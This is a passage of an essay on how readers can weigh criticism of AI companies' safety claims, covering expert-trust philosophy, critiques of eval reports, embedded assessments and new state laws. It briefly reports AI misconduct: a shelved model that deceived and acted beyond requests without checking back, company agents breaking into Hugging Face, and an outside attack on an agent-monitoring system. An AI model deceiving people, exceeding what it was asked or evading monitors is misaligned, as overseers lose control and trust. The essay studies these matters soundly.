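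Some evidence is harder to fake. A company that delays a profitable product because of a bad test result loses money, which few firms would do just to impress critics. Reviewers are more convincing if the insiders can't choose them and they don't come from the same circle. McLean concludes from Aberfan that regulators must not share the culture of the industry they regulate. Insiders could also make the date of a secret analysis checkable by putting the document through a hash function, like the one the NSA used for its curves, and publishing the resulting number. If someone later raised the objection, the insiders could show the document to a trusted reviewer, who would repeat the calculation to confirm that the text had not changed. This would prove only that the analysis existed by the date the number was published, so the reviewer would still have to judge whether it was any good and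 whether anyone had acted on it.

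## How to weigh public criticism of AI companies' safety claims

Someone who reads that an AI company's safety tests are flawed usually can't rerun the tests, so they have to decide whether to believe the company's specialists or the critic, who may also be a specialist. Philosophers have long studied how laypeople should make such choices, and some of their advice works well for disputes about AI companies.

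### How a layman can judge between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- credentials and other experts' opinions of their competence
- their interests and biases
- their past record

Novices struggle to judge experts' arguments because most of an expert's claims are "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't check them, and only some are "exoteric", meaning that a novice can. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is an esoteric question, but anyone can check whether a company's report gives the score that would have counted as dangerous.

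A novice can also watch how the experts argue. If one answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached speaker can give them without knowing much. This test works poorly on AI companies, which often don't reply to critics.

Counting experts can mislead because they may not have reached their opinions separately. Suppose that a critic would call a test faulty 80% of the time if it was faulty and 20% of the time if it was sound. The criticism is then four times as likely if the test is faulty, and it raises a reader's estimate from 50% to 80%. When a second person speaks up, the reader should multiply that four by

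chance of agreeing if the test is faulty / chance of agreeing if it is sound.

If a second, equally reliable critic reran the test separately and got the same result, that would multiply the odds by four again and raise the estimate from 80% to 94%. People who repost the first critic are equally likely to do so whether or not the critic is right, so even 500 reposts would leave the estimate at 80%. Similarly, agreement among a company's employees counts as only one piece of evidence if they all rely on the same internal test.

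Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with company sponsors. AI companies want to sell their models, but critics can have interests too. They may work for a rival or raise money by warning about AI, and evaluators may need a company's permission to continue their work.

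Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust them. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Claims about AI can often be checked within months, if the person who made them wrote down something definite.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about laypeople. She proposes that they judge experts' training, honesty and willingness to answer objections, and then look for a consensus among the trustworthy ones. Someone who keeps repeating a claim without addressing an opponent's rebuttal fails the third test, and a listener can notice this without knowing the subject. Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply these criteria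 to global warming.

AI safety claims are harder to judge than climate claims. Climate scientists have had decades to reach a consensus, while a safety report may concern a model that came out last week. Many of the people who know most about a model work for the company that built it. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model can't always wait. Her test of whether people answer objections and Goldman's tests of their interests and past records are the most useful here.

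### A critique of companies' test reports

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models' abilities were not too dangerous. His main objection was that the companies published test results without explaining why those results showed that the models were safe.

OpenAI gave o3 four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It did not say how it reached that conclusion or what results would have changed its mind. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the company's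 stronger safeguards. It repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman points out that a weaker model can still be dangerous.

The second objection was that companies underestimated their models because they did not get the best performance out of them. Researchers call this effort elicitation. When others repeated one set of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score rose from 5% to 100%. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts matter because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a

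1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and real users can often try again.

The first objection, about what the reports leave out, is well supported because anyone can check it by reading them. The evidence for the second is weaker. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation because the public information did not allow a systematic study. He also acknowledges that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its reasoning was wrong.

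No company answered in the discussion below the essay, but several readers did. One defended very high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can beat experts on them and still be much less useful in practice. This is a serious reply to the idea that high scores show danger. But the same reader could not see why Anthropic had treated only one of two similar models as possibly dangerous, and agreed that the company should explain its reasoning. Another reader asked who decides what counts as a good test, but neither reader disputed that the explanations were missing.

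### Checking the critique against a 2026 model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model that the company rated "critical" for hacking, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The rating means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI therefore claimed that its safeguards were strong enough, rather than that Astra was too weak to be dangerous.

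This largely removes the objection about elicitation for hacking, because underestimating a model's hacking ability matters less when the company already treats the model as dangerous. But the objection about missing explanations applies to the safeguards. OpenAI says that Astra is "significantly more robust" against jailbreaks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that Astra is hard enough to jailbreak. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4 with Opus 4 had the same weakness.

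On 9 September, six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Stein-Perlman had asked for this kind of explanation, and readers who saw only the first version missed it.

In a comment below the essay, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or decisions much. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model counts against that forecast. In August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. The company responded by expanding its safety testing and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

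However, the tests were probably not the only cause. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it held back certain larger training runs until late August. The attack may have influenced its decisions as much as the tests did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained that its existing precautions were good enough and that it had no reason to delay its work. The two companies took different positions, so a reader who wanted to defer to insiders that month would have had to choose which ones.

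### Four kinds of criticism

Stein-Perlman's essay contains several kinds of criticism, and a reply that settles one of them may be useless against another.

| Kind of criticism | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025 | The date, method and result of such a test |
| Faulty inference | The biology scores for o3 don't show that it is safe | The score that would have counted as dangerous, and the reason for choosing it |
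| Disputed value | A company should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it | No test result; someone with the authority to decide |
| Forecast | Test results will rarely change companies' decisions | What companies have done by an agreed date |

When critics point out a faulty inference in a safety claim, companies often respond by describing more tests. This doesn't help, however many tests they list, unless they also explain how the results support the conclusion.

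Disagreements about values are easy to mistake for disagreements about facts. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised a company blog post about its approach to safety. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Suppose two companies agree that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. If one releases models unless harm is more likely than not, and the other requires a risk below 1%, only the first will release this model. They could test it for another year, confirm the 5% figure, and still disagree about whether to release it. Kent's question about how much risk a particle collider should be allowed to pose was also about values.

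Many disputes mix factual questions with value judgments. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks covered by its safety framework in April 2025, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called it a mistake and wondered whether the company was just chasing revenue. A safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI told Fortune that it seemed reasonable to handle the risk through the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Researchers could investigate whether such a test can work, but how much political manipulation a company may risk for a faster release is a value judgment. Etzioni's remark about revenue concerns the company's motive, which outsiders are usually bad at judging.

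### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had also gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for directions.

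This is good evidence that insiders can catch a serious problem and act on it. Insiders in the seven cases compared earlier never made an expensive change because of their own early analysis, but here OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results. OpenAI had released the flattering update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but it is no longer true that safety tests never stop a release there.

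The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show how often the tests catch such problems. The public doesn't know what score the model needed, how far it fell short, or whether earlier models would have passed. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision but did not want the public to depend on it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process". He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying fault. If OpenAI retrains a model this way, a pass on the same tests will be weaker evidence of safety than a pass on new ones. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared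 the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

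The researchers disagree. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The three researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

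In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, nobody at the company knows what is allowed. They worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They also worry that OpenAI may retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denies, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

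Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and both sides have an obvious interest in their own version. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI had good reason to enforce, or the company may have used a rule as a pretext. An independent reviewer would need to see the messages, the policy as it stood when the researchers sent them, and how OpenAI had treated other people who did the same thing.

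The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever the reason for them. An engineer who has noticed a fault but isn't sure what the rules allow now has more reason to keep quiet when an outside evaluator asks. The only evidence of this effect so far is the three researchers' own account, and nobody has measured it. But it would matter, because METR and Redwood Research had to rely on OpenAI's staff to explain the company's systems and supply missing records. Readers of any outside review therefore need to know whether employees could speak to the reviewers without risking their jobs.

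### Making safety claims checkable

Several proposals would let independent people check what the public can't see. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The other trial was the six-day investigation at OpenAI.

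The first trial is direct evidence that a competent outsider with good access can find things insiders missed, but it covered only part of one system at one company.

The chief executives of both companies have since promised more. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators similar access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. A reader can treat these promises as forecasts and check them. Charnock and colleagues recommend standards that would make this easier:

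- Evaluators should assess the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months.
- They should see what employees doing similar work can see, and the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request.
- The company should be able to remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators should say when a removal affects their conclusions.
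- A named senior employee should be responsible for the company's response, and unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body.

Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits that would cover a company's security and decision-making as well as its models. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more non-public information. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels. Knowing an audit's level would help readers, because "independently reviewed" can describe anything from a few interviews to months of unrestricted access. Each audit would also state its assumptions and would lapse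 when they stopped being true.

Some checks on safety claims are becoming law. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage severe risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require published frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

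These laws depend heavily on how precisely companies write their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one briefly, and an auditor could confirm only that the discussion took place. The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, and companies may have revised their frameworks since. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

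### Objections to outside checks

One objection is that assessments take up employees' time and may delay other work, and continuous assessment would be a far greater burden than a three-week trial. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a member of staff to help the evaluators, which would reduce the burden but not remove it. This objection seems weak for the largest companies, since a single METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses in three weeks. It would be stronger if the same rules applied to small developers.

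Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because evaluators who work inside a company will see trade secrets by accident. The company can supervise them, keep them away from unrelated projects, limit what they take off the premises, and make them wait before joining a competitor. Some material is safer to inspect in the company's offices than over a remote connection. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers, and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. Clear rules about what employees may tell evaluators would also help, and might have prevented the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR.

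The hardest problem is that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that fear of discouraging other companies had influenced some of their drafting. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. They also want other ways of paying for audits, and a body to oversee auditors, as the United States has for company accounts. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the outcome.

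These remedies mostly don't exist yet. A legal duty to hire an auditor, like the one in Illinois, prevents a company from punishing a critical auditor by abandoning audits. But a company that may choose its auditor can still hire a friendlier one the next year. Until that changes, outside reviews deserve more weight when the reviewers publish their contract terms and report something the company would have preferred to leave out.

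### A procedure for a new critique

A reader who comes across a new criticism of an AI company's safety claims can go through these steps, most of which take a few minutes:

1. Restate the criticism as a single claim that could turn out to be false, and decide whether it concerns a missing test, a faulty inference, a value or a forecast. If it mixes several, judge each separately.
2. Find the passage in the company's own document. Check that the critic has described it fairly, and look for later versions and change logs.
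3. Look for a reply from the company or anyone else, and check that it answers this objection rather than a similar one.
4. Count separate pieces of evidence instead of people. Ten posts about one test result are one piece of evidence.
5. Note what each side stands to gain, and whether its earlier predictions came true.
6. Ask what would settle the matter and who could see it. If only insiders could, find out whether an independent evaluator has looked, what access they had and who could edit their report.
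7. Look for a decision that changed, such as a delayed release or a new release gate.
8. Write down a rough probability that the criticism is right, and a date or event that should prompt another look, such as the next system card.
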